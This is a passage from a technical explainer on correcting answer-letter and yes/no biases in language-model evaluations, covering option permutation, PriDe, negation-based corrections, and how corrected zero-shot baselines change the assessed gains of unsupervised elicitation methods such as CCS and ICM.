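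Still, bias rose slightly on average when the correction came from another model or prompt, so reusing a correction is risky. *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* tested other models in 2025 and found that three of the four model families leaned toward "Yes" on COMPS but toward "No" on EWoK, which also suggests that reuse is risky. An evaluator should therefore measure the prior again whenever the model, the questions or the prompt change, including any solved examples in the prompt. Batch calibration needs no extra runs for this, while RBCorr needs about 100 labelled questions.

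## Cancelling the prior by reordering the options

A correction based on average scores needs questions whose correct answers are balanced, or at least occur in known proportions. For lettered questions, one can avoid this requirement by asking each question several times with the options under different letters. If every option appears equally often under every letter, the model's letter preferences help all the options equally and largely cancel.

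### Full and cyclic permutation

Let b(l) be the sum of a letter's token bias and position bias. An option o under letter l scores evidence(o) + b(l), and its average over the n letters is

evidence(o) + (1/n) Σ_l b(l)

The last term is the same for every option, so only the evidence affects the ranking. The evaluator doesn't need to know whether the bias is toward an option's letter or its position.

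Full permutation uses all n! orders, which means 24 runs for four options and 120 for five. Cyclic permutation uses only the n rotations of the list. With options w, x, y and z, these are:

| Run | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w | x | y | z |
| 2 | x | y | z | w |
| 3 | y | z | w | x |
| 4 | z | w | x | y |

Zheng and colleagues average the probabilities that each option receives over the set R of orders:

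P̄(o) = (1/|R|) Σ_{r in R} P(letter of o in order r | question, order r)

Averaging log-probabilities instead would cancel an additive prior exactly, while averaging probabilities can pick the wrong option when two are close. Suppose a model's prior for A, B and C is 60%, 30% and 10%, and its belief is 48% for option w, 52% for x and almost nothing for y. Over the three rotations, w gets an average probability of 50.6% and x gets 49.4%, so w wins even though x has the higher belief. Full permutation avoids this mistake because every order is matched by one with w and x swapped.

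A majority vote over the chosen letters loses more information than averaging the probabilities. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, give the example of a question about what is most useful in a power failure. A heavily compressed version of Qwen3-0.6B answered "A" in all four rotations, so each option would get one vote. But the average probability was 0.38 for the correct option (torches and batteries) and 0.24 for the runner-up. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes small models that chose the first letter about 95% of the time, and scores them by summing log-probabilities over the four rotations.

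The extra runs cost less if the question comes before the options, because the model can process it once and reuse the result. With k orders, a question of Q tokens and options of O tokens in total, this saves a share of

(k − 1)Q / (k(Q + O))

of the tokens. If the question and the options are equally long, 24 orders save 48%. Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, report savings of up to 54.4%.

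### How PriDe estimates the prior

Zheng and colleagues designed PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation, to avoid reordering every question. It relies on the assumption, described earlier, that the probability of letter l in order r is proportional to its prior π(l) times the belief β(o) in its option:

P(l | r) = π(l) β(o) / Z_r

Z_r makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives

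log P(l | r) = log π(l) + log β(o) − log Z_r

Now keep the letter fixed and add up over the n rotations. Every option appears under the letter once, so the sum is

Σ_r log P(l | r) = n log π(l) + Σ_o log β(o) − Σ_r log Z_r

The last two terms are the same for every letter. Dividing by n and applying softmax over the letters removes them and leaves the prior:

π(l) = softmax_l [ (1/n) Σ_r log P(l | r) ]

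Averaging each letter's log-probabilities across the reordered runs isolates the prior, and averaging each option's log-probabilities across the same runs isolates the belief.

PriDe starts with a random sample of the test questions, typically 5%. It runs each one in all n rotations, answers it by cyclic permutation and computes its prior, then averages these priors into one shared prior. Each remaining question needs only one run, in its original order. PriDe divides that run's letter probabilities by the shared prior and chooses the letter with the largest result. With four options and a 5% sample, PriDe takes 1.15 times as many runs as an ordinary test, and it can be used without knowing the correct answers.

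### A question with two options

Suppose that a model gives "A" a probability of 0.7 when option x is under A, and 0.6 when option y is under A. It chooses "A" both times and so contradicts itself. Let b be the prior for "A" and e the belief in x over y, both in log-odds. Then

b + e = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847

b − e = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405

The average of the two log-odds gives b = 0.626, a prior of 0.65 for "A". Half their difference gives e = 0.221, a belief of 0.555 in x, so the corrected answer is x by a small margin. If another question gives "A" a probability of 0.6 in its single run, the log-odds are 0.405. PriDe subtracts 0.626 from this, gets −0.221, and answers "B".

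Two unknowns can always be chosen to fit two runs exactly, so this calculation can't be used to check its assumptions. A check is possible with four options, because four rotations give 12 independent log-odds and the model behind PriDe has only six unknowns, three for the prior and three for the beliefs.

### Effects on bias and accuracy

Zheng and colleagues compared PriDe with cyclic permutation on their 20 models. These are zero-shot results on MMLU, with RStd in percentage points:

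| Model | RStd, none | RStd, PriDe | RStd, cyclic | Accuracy, none | Accuracy, PriDe | Accuracy, cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 18.5 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 33.7% | 35.3% | 43.5% |
| Llama-30B | 8.5 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 53.1% | 54.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.0 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 35.8% | 40.2% | 46.6% |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.1 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 64.0% | 64.3% | 66.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 24.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 24.7% | 27.0% | 33.3% |
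| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 67.2% | 68.0% | 69.8% |

PriDe removed most of the imbalance where it was large, but it raised RStd in Llama-2-70B, which had little imbalance before the correction. Averaged over all the models, PriDe lowered RStd by 5.6 points on ARC-Challenge and 6.9 on CommonsenseQA, while cyclic permutation lowered it by 8.6 and 11.2 points.

The difference in accuracy was much larger. On MMLU, PriDe gained 1.2 points on average and cyclic permutation gained 4.9. Part of PriDe's gain comes from the 5% of questions that it answers by cyclic permutation, so dividing by the shared prior added only about 1 point on the rest. Most of the gain from cyclic permutation must therefore come from something other than removing the shared prior. Cyclic permutation also removes priors that differ between questions and averages out random errors. Zheng and colleagues compare it to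 combining several expert models, and found that it changed even answers that the model had given with high confidence.

Cyclic permutation left an average RStd of 3.7 on MMLU. This doesn't have to be a remaining letter preference, because the averaged answer is the same whichever rotation one starts from. The questions with "D" as the correct answer may be harder than those with "A". Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, show how this can happen. They had GPT-4.1 mini score each MMLU option separately, without a list. Nearly all the correct answers that refer to other options, such as "all of the above", were at D. The model's accuracy on questions with "D" as the correct answer was 77.4%, but it rose to 82.6% when they left out the questions with such answers.

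### Do the assumptions hold?

PriDe assumes that the order of the options doesn't change the model's beliefs, and that all questions share one prior. If both were exactly true and the estimate were exact, a corrected model would choose the same option in every order. Ok and colleagues tested this on 41 base and tuned models and 12 benchmarks. They compared PriDe with a method that asks each question in a given order and in reverse, then multiplies the two probabilities of each option. These results are for questions with at least three options:

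| Correction | Accuracy range | Questions that became consistent | Questions that became inconsistent | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | – | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 3.5% | 2.7% | +0.5 points |
| Reversal | 8.2 points | 15.9% | 0.9% | +2.8 points |
| PriDe, then reversal | 5.3 points | 16.7% | 1.0% | +2.9 points |

The accuracy range is the difference between a model's highest and lowest accuracy when all the correct answers are moved to each letter in turn. A question is consistent if the model chooses the same option in every rotation. PriDe reduced the range by over 40% but left almost as many inconsistent questions as before. Dividing by the same prior with its letters shuffled lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, so the estimate does capture real information about the letters. But a shared prior evidently explains only a small part of why answers change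 with the order. Ok and colleagues don't separate errors in the estimate from preferences that are specific to a question.

The answer was wrong for about 39% of the questions that reversal made consistent. Reversal also can't cancel every letter preference, since it pairs A with D and B with C. It removes a preference that rises or falls steadily from A to D, but leaves a preference for the two outer letters over the inner ones. For a model that favours only "A", it leaves a weaker preference for both "A" and "D".

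Cyclic permutation allows each question to have its own prior, so it can test whether beliefs change with the order of the options. Khan and colleagues averaged each of two small Qwen3 models' predictions over the four rotations of the original list, and again over the four rotations of the reversed list. If order didn't affect beliefs, the two averages should nearly always give the same answer. They disagreed on 19% of questions for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 15% for the 1.7-billion one. Without averaging, single orders disagreed on 42% and 28% of questions respectively, so averaging removed only about half of the disagreement. Averaging still raised accuracy by 5.3 and 3.8 points.

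One reason may be that rotation mostly preserves an option's neighbours. In the table of rotations, x follows w in every run except the one that starts with x. If reading w first makes x look better, the rotations don't balance this effect. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the model switches from "Mickey Mouse" to "Bugs Bunny" when the correct answer stays in place and the other options move. A fixed preference for a letter or place would not explain this switch, which happens with and without option letters.

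The effect of order may be small in the strongest current models. Ok and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol gave different answers to only 3.6% of their MMLU questions across the four rotations, and that reordering changed its answers about as often as repeating the same prompt did.

### Using one prior for other subjects

Zheng and colleagues also estimated a prior on one set of questions and applied it to another, using ARC-Challenge and the four subject groups of MMLU. On average over the 20 models, the transferred priors still reduced selection bias. Accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different, for example when a prior from the humanities or STEM questions was used on ARC. Priors transferred slightly less well with five examples in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues recommend re-estimating the prior when the subject changes.

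This looks much better than the low success rate that Bhatt and Ivanova found when they moved a mean correction between datasets. Bhatt and Ivanova used a stricter criterion, which probably explains much of the difference, since Zheng and colleagues looked only at average changes. On average, moving a correction between datasets also slightly raised accuracy in Bhatt and Ivanova's tests.

The format probably matters too. Zheng and colleagues transferred only letter priors between exam questions in the same format. Bhatt and Ivanova also transferred priors for "Yes" and "No", and a model can favor "Yes" on one dataset and "No" on another. PriDe also estimates the prior by comparing different orders of the same question, so the question's difficulty largely cancels. A mean over balanced questions can still include a difference in how clearly the model recognizes "Yes" and "No" cases, and that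 difference may not carry over to another dataset.

The choice of models may have favoured PriDe, because several of the older Llama and Falcon models had very large letter biases. Correcting such a model can help even if the estimated prior is imperfect, while a newer model with little bias on MMLU has almost nothing to gain. None of these studies ran both estimators on the same models and datasets with the same criterion, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes.

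### Changing the model instead

Some later methods try to make a single run less sensitive to order. Choi and colleagues looked for the bias in the network's final layers. For each of 32 questions, they shuffled the options and subtracted the average internal state on correctly answered orders from the average on incorrectly answered ones. They then averaged these differences across the questions and set to zero the rows of the output matrix that interacted most with the result. In their tests on ARC-Challenge, this raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 52.3% to 56.7%, but Mistral-7B-Instruct's fell from 67.4% to 67.2%.

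Adding an "I don't know" option and ignoring it when choosing the answer helped more, giving 60.7% and 69.8%. With both changes, Llama 3 reached 65.3%. The unmodified model scored 65.7% when Choi and colleagues let it write out its answer, so the changes may mostly have fixed a problem with reading answers from logits. Their rule for choosing rows adds up effects over the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't specifically find rows that favour one letter over another.

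Guda and colleagues instead train a small set of added weights, without using the correct answers, to make each option's probability vary less when the options are reordered. A model could meet this goal by giving every option the same probability, so they add a penalty for spreading probability evenly. They report that their measure of variation fell by 58% on average. But this training rewards consistent answers whether or not they are correct, and it changes the model that an evaluator may want to measure.

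Another approach, Set-Based Prompting, changes which tokens can attend to each other and how the network encodes their positions, so that the order of the options cannot affect the output. Hanna and Feng report that accuracy stays essentially unchanged. Scoring each option in a separate prompt also removes the effect of order, but the model can no longer compare the options. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for scores from 0 to 100, whether it was right on 21.2% of MMLU questions depended on how ties were broken.

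### True/false questions

A true/false question has no list to rotate, but one can ask about a statement and its negation, or swap which word means "correct". The two methods cancel different preferences. Let e be the evidence for a statement, b the token bias toward "True", and a the model's tendency to accept any claim put to it. If these simply add up, the log-odds of "True" over "False" are:

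| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Statement, "True" means correct | e + a + b |
| Negation, "True" means correct | −e + a + b |
| Statement, "False" means correct | −e − a + b |
| Negation, "False" means correct | e − a + b |

Half the difference between the first two scores is e, so negation cancels both the tendency to agree (a) and the token bias (b). Half the difference between the first and third is e + a, so swapping the words cancels the token bias but leaves the tendency to agree. Using all four prompts can separate e, a and b. Swapping only the letters attached to "true" and "false" would leave a preference for the word itself, which was the larger problem for LLaVA-1.5-7B in the tests with pictures.

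The calculation assumes that the evidence is equally strong in each wording, and negation can easily break this assumption. Suppose that e is 1 and the two preferences add up to 2. The statement scores 3 and its negation should score 1, so half the difference is 1 and half the sum is 2, which are the correct evidence and prior. If "not" has too little effect on the model's score, the negation might score 2.6. Half the difference is then 0.2, and the estimated prior rises to 2.8. If "not" has no effect, the subtraction removes all the evidence.

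Hasan and colleagues found that some models handle negated questions badly, although the ambiguity of "Yes" explains part of that result. Moore and colleagues warn that reversing the polarity of a yes/no question may reverse a model's apparent behaviour, but they don't test this. Computing AUROC separately for the original statements and the negations is a useful check. A constant prior doesn't affect AUROC, so a much lower figure for the negations means they are harder for the model. In that case, a fixed threshold on the original statements may work better.

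Swapping the words has a similar weakness. An instruction to answer "False" when a statement is correct conflicts with how nearly all training text uses the word. A base model may not follow it, and if so, the subtraction would again remove the evidence. Neutral labels, such as "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, are probably easier to swap, but the model may need solved examples to learn the assignment, and these can add their own biases.

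None of the studies discussed here measures how much either method improves a base model's true/false accuracy. Because the methods use two prompts, some of any gain could come from averaging two measurements rather than from removing the prior. In the invented true/false example, averaging two scores with independent errors would raise accuracy from 84.1% to 92.1% even if there were no prior to remove.

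Pairs of statements that differ in one noun, as in COMPS, avoid the difficulty of handling "not". But choosing the higher-scoring statement in each pair relies on knowing that exactly one of them is true. This makes the task easier than judging each statement alone, so accuracies on the two tasks aren't directly comparable.

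## Corrected zero-shot accuracy as a baseline for elicitation

Researchers often judge an elicitation method by how much of the gap it closes between a model's zero-shot accuracy and the accuracy it reaches with golden labels (correct answers supplied from outside the model). If an answer prior lowers the zero-shot accuracy, a better threshold alone would close part of that gap. A method that mostly removes a preference for "True" can therefore seem to reveal hidden knowledge.

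### The gap recovered

The usual measure is

gap recovered = (method accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (golden-label accuracy − baseline accuracy)

The invented true/false model with a prior of 2 scores 57.9% raw and 84.1% with the right threshold. Suppose a new method raises its accuracy to 86% and golden labels raise it to 88%.

| Baseline | Accuracy | Points gained by the method | Points available | Gap recovered |
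|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 57.9% | 28.1 | 30.1 | 93% |
| Corrected | 84.1% | 1.9 | 3.9 | 49% |

Moving the threshold alone would recover 87% of the raw gap. The method improves on that by only 1.9 points.

The share of the gap recovered is fairer when measured from the corrected baseline, but also noisier. On 1,000 test questions, an accuracy of 86% has a standard error of 1.1 points. This is equivalent to about 4 percentage points of the gap measured from the raw baseline and 28 measured from the corrected one. Testing everything on the same questions reduces the noise, but when little accuracy is left to gain, the gain in points is more informative than the share of the gap recovered.

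The gap recovered also depends on the ceiling. Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned base models on golden labels and found that accuracy rose by about 10 points when the training set grew from roughly 2,000 examples to 30,000. The unsupervised methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the model learns something new in the larger runs, in which case those runs no longer measure what it already knew. In the invented example, with a ceiling of 94%, the gap recovered relative to the corrected baseline would fall from 49% to 19%.

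### Contrast-consistent search

An early paper on unsupervised elicitation did correct its baseline. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a model's knowledge in its internal activations instead of its answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), completes each question once with "Yes" and once with "No" and records the activations for both. It then fits a probe that turns the activations into a probability that the completed statement is true. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the two completions, the training minimizes the average of

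[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second rules out the easy solution of giving both a probability of one half. Both terms can be computed without knowing the correct answer.

For the zero-shot baseline, they averaged the log-probability over the tokens of each answer and chose the positive answer when its score exceeded the other's by more than γ. They set γ so that each answer was chosen half the time. This is equivalent to subtracting the median log-odds score, and it suited their data because they had balanced the labels in all ten datasets. The table gives average accuracies and the gap recovered, calculated from both baselines. The ceiling is the accuracy of a probe trained on correct labels.

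| Model | Raw zero-shot | Corrected zero-shot | CCS | Ceiling | Gap recovered, raw | Gap recovered, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1% | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% | 10% | −14% |
| DeBERTa | 68.6% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-J | 53.2% | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% | 34% | 26% |
| T5 | 55.4% | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% | 55% | 49% |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8% | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% | 41% | 18% |
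| Average | 62.8% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% | 40% | 24% |

Burns and colleagues claim that CCS beats the corrected baseline by an average of 4 points. Its average lead over the raw baseline would have been 8.4 points. With RoBERTa, whether CCS helps depends on which baseline is used. The average excludes a sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat the corrected baseline by 5.7 points with GPT-J, the only ordinary left-to-right base model in the table.

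A raw baseline would also have been unfair because CCS contains a prior correction of its own. Before training the probe, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of the "Yes" completions from the activation of each one, and do the same for "No", to remove the effect of the word itself. In a linear probe, this shifts the difference between the two completions' scores by the same constant on every question, much like subtracting a model's average log-odds from its log-odds on each question.

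In one experiment, CCS had an advantage over zero-shot that a threshold can't explain. Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% even after correction, while its CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The corrected answers were still split evenly, so the misleading examples must have made the model's answers less informative about which option was correct, while CCS could still find that information in the activations.

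### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, reported much larger gains over zero-shot prompting. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. A set of labelled examples gets the score

U = α Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

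where y_i is the label of example x_i and α sets the weight of the first term. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds likeliest with the other labelled examples in the prompt, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, though less often as the search goes on. Wen and colleagues then put the finished labels in a long prompt or fine-tune the model on them.

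Simple rules determine which labels contradict each other. Two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right, and if reply A is better than reply B, then B isn't better than A. Without such rules, the search can give every example the same label, which makes the labels easy to predict. When Wen and colleagues removed the rules, the search rarely did this on TruthfulQA but almost always did on Alpaca, the set of compared replies. The Alpaca rule requires one "True" and one "False" for each pair of opposite claims, so it also keeps any general preference for "True" out of the training labels.

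For the zero-shot baseline, Wen and colleagues gave the pretrained model a prompt that Anthropic had optimized to make base models behave like assistants, followed by a question ending in "I think this Claim is", and compared the model's scores for "True" and "False". They describe no correction for an answer prior. Llama 3.1 70B reached about 60% accuracy on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca, and Llama 3.1 8B reached about 48% on GSM8K. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels gave 90.9% on TruthfulQA and 77.0% on GSM8K, compared with 92.0% and 78.1% for golden labels.

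By these figures, ICM recovers 96% of the gap on GSM8K. A better baseline would hardly change that percentage, because ICM comes so close to the ceiling. If a corrected baseline scored 65%, ICM would still recover 92% of the gap. But its gain would shrink from 29 points to 12, and the claim that the model's abilities were almost invisible before elicitation would no longer hold.

There is some evidence that 48% understates what could be read from the model. Wen and colleagues also ran CCS, which reached 67.0% on GSM8K without training on labels. This figure is optimistic because they report results for the best layer and the better of the probe's two possible directions. On Alpaca, CCS reached only 53.0%, so the low zero-shot score there may have had little to do with a misplaced threshold.

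Wen and colleagues cite the near-chance zero-shot scores as one reason to doubt that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining. A low raw score is weak evidence that they hadn't, because a model that answers "True" to everything scores 50% on a balanced test however much it has memorized. Its AUROC would be better evidence.

Another experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that ICM does more than correct a prior. They compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were placed at random. Both sets show the model the format and the allowed answers, but long prompts with ICM's labels always gave substantially higher accuracy. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task.

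### The moral-judgement study

Studies can easily reuse a raw baseline from earlier work. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used ICM to label moral judgements with four base models. They took their baselines from Wen and colleagues, including the assistant prompt, and describe no correction for the models' answer priors. On everyday moral questions, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67% to 96% for Mistral 7B. The gains were smaller on questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant, from 52% to 60% for Llama and from 49% to 60% for Mistral.

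Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have moral reasoning abilities that ICM brings out. The final accuracies support some version of this, because a model with no relevant knowledge couldn't reach 96% on a reasonably balanced test. But without AUROC or the share of "True" answers, a reader can't tell how much of Mistral's 29-point gain would have come from adjusting the decision threshold alone.

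Their test of social bias has a more serious problem. It consists of 8,094 statements that some group has, or should have, a human right, and measures how often a model fails to affirm the right. The base models failed in 11.97% of cases on average, and ICM in 4.1%. But a model that answered "True" to everything would apparently never fail. ICM can give every example the same label if no rule prevents it, as it did on Alpaca, and these statements don't obviously contradict one another. The lower failure rate could therefore partly reflect a stronger preference for "True". Adding false statements about rights to the test would show whether it does.

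### Random labels and bootstrapping

Shrivastava and colleagues tested which parts of ICM matter, using the same four datasets. Prompts with randomly labelled examples recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and long prompts with golden labels. Iterative fine-tuning on labels made this way recovered 62% to 96% of the corresponding gap. Since random labels contain no information about which statements are true, most of the raw gap on some tasks must have had other causes, such as the format or the prior.

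Their best simple method also uses bootstrapping, which means feeding a model's predictions back to it as examples. They collected zero-shot predictions on some training questions and put eight in each prompt, four labeled "True" and four labeled "False". They then put 128 of the resulting predictions in each new prompt. When they also removed contradictions between rounds, the method recovered 83% to 100% of the gap using prompting and 91% to 99% using fine-tuning.

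Both steps correct a prior, as the invented model with b = 2 shows. Its zero-shot labels are 57.9% accurate. Its rare "False" answers are right 99% of the time, and its frequent "True" answers only 54% of the time. Drawing equal numbers of each gives examples whose labels are 77% accurate. If the statements come in pairs with one true and one false, removing contradictions raises accuracy to 92.1%, because labelling the higher-scoring statement "True" cancels the prior.

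Shrivastava and colleagues found that, on Alpaca and GSM8K, fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions nearly matched fine-tuning on golden labels once they had removed the contradictions, even without bootstrapping. The second calculation may help to explain this result. However, removing contradictions brings in outside information, because the model doesn't have to work out that only one of two opposite claims can be true.

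On GSM8K, the rule labels the highest-scoring solution "True", along with any others that give the same numerical answer, but only if the highest score is above zero. Otherwise it labels every solution "False". This corrects an excess of "True" answers but not an excess of "False" answers.

On TruthfulQA, the rule gives away information about the correct labels. Following Wen and colleagues' setup, Shrivastava and colleagues required all the true answers to a question to share one label and all the false ones to share the other. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the listed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all of which are false. A model that can rule out London then gets the other three right without having to judge them. The results with this rule therefore don't count as unsupervised, and Shrivastava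 and colleagues warn that ICM's score on TruthfulQA may have benefited in the same way.

None of these ratios uses a corrected baseline. On GSM8K, prompts with four random labels recovered about 59% of the raw gap, but a better threshold might have raised accuracy just as much. If so, the prompts recovered none of the corrected gap.

### Disputed zero-shot figures

Two teams can measure different baselines for the same task even when neither corrects for a prior. On the Gender task, where a model judges whether a man wrote a blog post, Wen and colleagues reported an accuracy of about 65% zero-shot and 80% with golden labels. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% and 78%, which shrank the gap between zero-shot and golden-label accuracy from about 15 points to 3. A method that scored 75% would have recovered two thirds of the 15-point gap but none of the 3-point gap. Shrivastava and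 colleagues don't know why the results differ, but they suspect that differences in prompt format played a part.

Wen and colleagues' prompts also contained the stray space described in the first section. Removing it raised zero-shot accuracy only slightly, so the space explains little of the low zero-shot scores. Accuracy with random labels rose more, so removing the space would have made random labels look even better against the baseline.

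ICM's figures are also uncertain. Shrivastava and colleagues used the published code and settings that Wen and colleagues had confirmed. Label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. On Gender, it peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. Identifying the peak in order to stop there would have required correct labels. Shrivastava and colleagues had to use the published ICM results for comparison, and those came from prompts with the stray space.

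### Ranking instead of accuracy

In part of their February 2026 study, Canavan and colleagues avoided using a threshold by measuring how well each method's truth scores rank statements, using AUROC. A constant prior doesn't affect AUROC, so zero-shot prompting is a fair baseline without correction.

They used this measure to study training sets with unequal numbers of true and false statements. For GSM8K, they varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100% and tested on problems with one correct and one incorrect solution each. CCS did significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct than when the set was balanced. So did a related probe based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the differences between the two completions vary most. When all the training solutions were incorrect, both probes did at least as well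 as with a balanced set.

Canavan and colleagues found the second result surprising. If every solution is wrong, every "True" completion is false and every "False" completion is true, so subtracting each group's average should remove the information about truth along with the effect of the word. They don't explain why the probes still worked.

AUROC may not reflect all the harm from unequal labels. Once a probe's direction is fixed, subtracting a wrong average shifts all its test scores equally, so their order does not change. For example, estimating the invented model's prior from false statements only gives 1 instead of 2, which lowers accuracy from 84.1% to 73.9% but leaves AUROC at 92.1%. Unequal labels can lower AUROC only by making training produce a worse direction. Anyone who turns a probe's scores into yes/no decisions could therefore see larger losses than Canavan and colleagues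 measured.

The results were worse on a more realistic task, telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only one method had an AUROC above 75%. That method, a probe trained on a separate set of easy labelled claims, reached 87% with Llama 3.1 70B but 67% with the 8B model. In their summary of the work in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) add that performance was already low with balanced training sets, partly because of features such as answer length. Adjusting the threshold cannot correct for a probe that has learned to detect length.

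### What AUROC leaves open

AUROC doesn't determine where to put the threshold. A commenter on *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, a LessWrong discussion of ICM, notes that developers usually choose a classifier's threshold by the false-alarm rate they can tolerate. The invented model has an AUROC of 92.1%, but at a threshold that lets only 1% of false statements pass as true, it accepts just 37% of the true ones. Two methods with the same AUROC can differ a lot at such a strict threshold.

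AUROC can also hide or exaggerate problems when a test mixes several kinds of question. Suppose half the statements have a prior of 0 and half have a prior of 2, and the model separates true from false equally well in both halves. AUROC is 92.1% in each half but 83.5% for the whole test, because many false statements from one half score higher than true ones from the other. Computing AUROC separately for each dataset and prompt format prevents this.

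A good ranking also doesn't guarantee that the size of a score reflects how sure the model should be. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, and hoped the opinions would get middling scores. They measured the share of variance in the combined scores that came from GSM8K, which is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution and approaches 100% if the opinions all get middling scores. Some methods had an AUROC above 80% on GSM8K, but none of the unsupervised ones reached 60% on this second measure. Bootstrapped prompting ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct.

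Methods that train on labels they generate also need a threshold during training, even if the final test uses AUROC. A prior that makes most of those labels "True" can corrupt the training set, and using AUROC afterward can't undo that.

### Which corrections a baseline may use

A baseline should be given the same information as the method it is compared with. If the method isn't allowed to use labels, the baseline shouldn't be either. But if the method relies on balanced data or on pairs of contradictory statements, a baseline without that information makes the method look better than it is.

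| Correction | What it needs besides the model | Fair for a baseline without labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty inputs such as "N/A" | Nothing | Yes |
| Negated statements or swapped answer words | Reworded prompts | Yes |
| Random words from the task | Unlabelled questions | Yes |
| Examples with random labels | Unlabelled questions | Yes |
| Reordered options, including PriDe | Unlabelled questions | Yes |
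| Subtracting the average or median score | Unlabelled questions, roughly balanced | If the method also relies on balance |
| Matching a stated balance | Unlabelled questions and their balance | If the method also knows the balance |
| Averaging over pairs with one true statement each | Unlabelled pairs | If the method also uses the pairs |
| RBCorr | Labels to choose a balanced set | No |
| Leave-one-out calibration | Correctly labelled examples | No |
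| Threshold chosen for the best accuracy | Labels | No |

Averaging over pairs would be the natural choice for a comparison with ICM on Alpaca. The training set has about 1,000 pairs of opposite claims, and exactly one claim in each pair is true, so the average log-odds estimates the prior without labels. In the invented model, an estimate from that many pairs would have a standard error of about 0.02. The evaluator could then apply the threshold to single test statements, where no pairs are available. On a task without pairs or a known balance, the average can be far off, as in the example with 90% true statements. Empty inputs or random labels are easier to defend there, even if they correct less.

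Corrections that need labels are still useful for diagnosis. The best threshold chosen with labels shows how much of the raw gap any fixed threshold could close. An evaluator can report that figure beside the fair baseline, as long as they don't present it as an unsupervised result.

Small uses of labels are easy to miss. CCS doesn't determine which of a probe's two directions means "true", so Burns and colleagues chose the direction with the higher test accuracy, and Canavan and colleagues chose the one with the higher AUROC. This raises the expected accuracy of a probe that has learned nothing from 50% to 52% on 400 balanced questions, but it matters little for a probe far above chance. Choosing the best of many layers or prompts can add more, and a baseline with a single fixed prompt doesn't get this advantage.

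### What to report

Six results would let a reader tell whether an improvement comes from a better threshold or better evidence: raw zero-shot accuracy, corrected zero-shot accuracy, accuracy with randomly labelled examples, AUROC, the share of each answer, and accuracy with golden labels. The table shows possible values for the invented model. It assumes that random labels halve the prior and change nothing else, that the scores stay normally distributed, and that the new method and the golden labels each remove the prior entirely.

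| | Accuracy | Share of "True" answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, raw | 57.9% | 92.0% | 92.1% |
| Zero-shot, corrected | 84.1% | 50.0% | 92.1% |
| Examples with random labels | 73.9% | 73.9% | 92.1% |
| New method | 86.0% | 50.0% | 93.7% |
| Golden labels | 88.0% | 50.0% | 95.2% |

Random labels recover 53% of the raw gap here without improving the ranking. The new method raises AUROC by 1.6 points, about half the gain from golden labels. This agrees with the 49% of the gap it recovers when the gap is measured from the corrected baseline.

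All accuracies should be measured on the same test questions, with balanced accuracy added if true and false statements aren't equally common. The corrected row should be labeled with the correction and the information it used. Random-label accuracy should be averaged over several draws of examples. The golden-label row should use the same number of examples and the same kind of prompting or training as the new method, so that learning from extra labels doesn't raise the ceiling.
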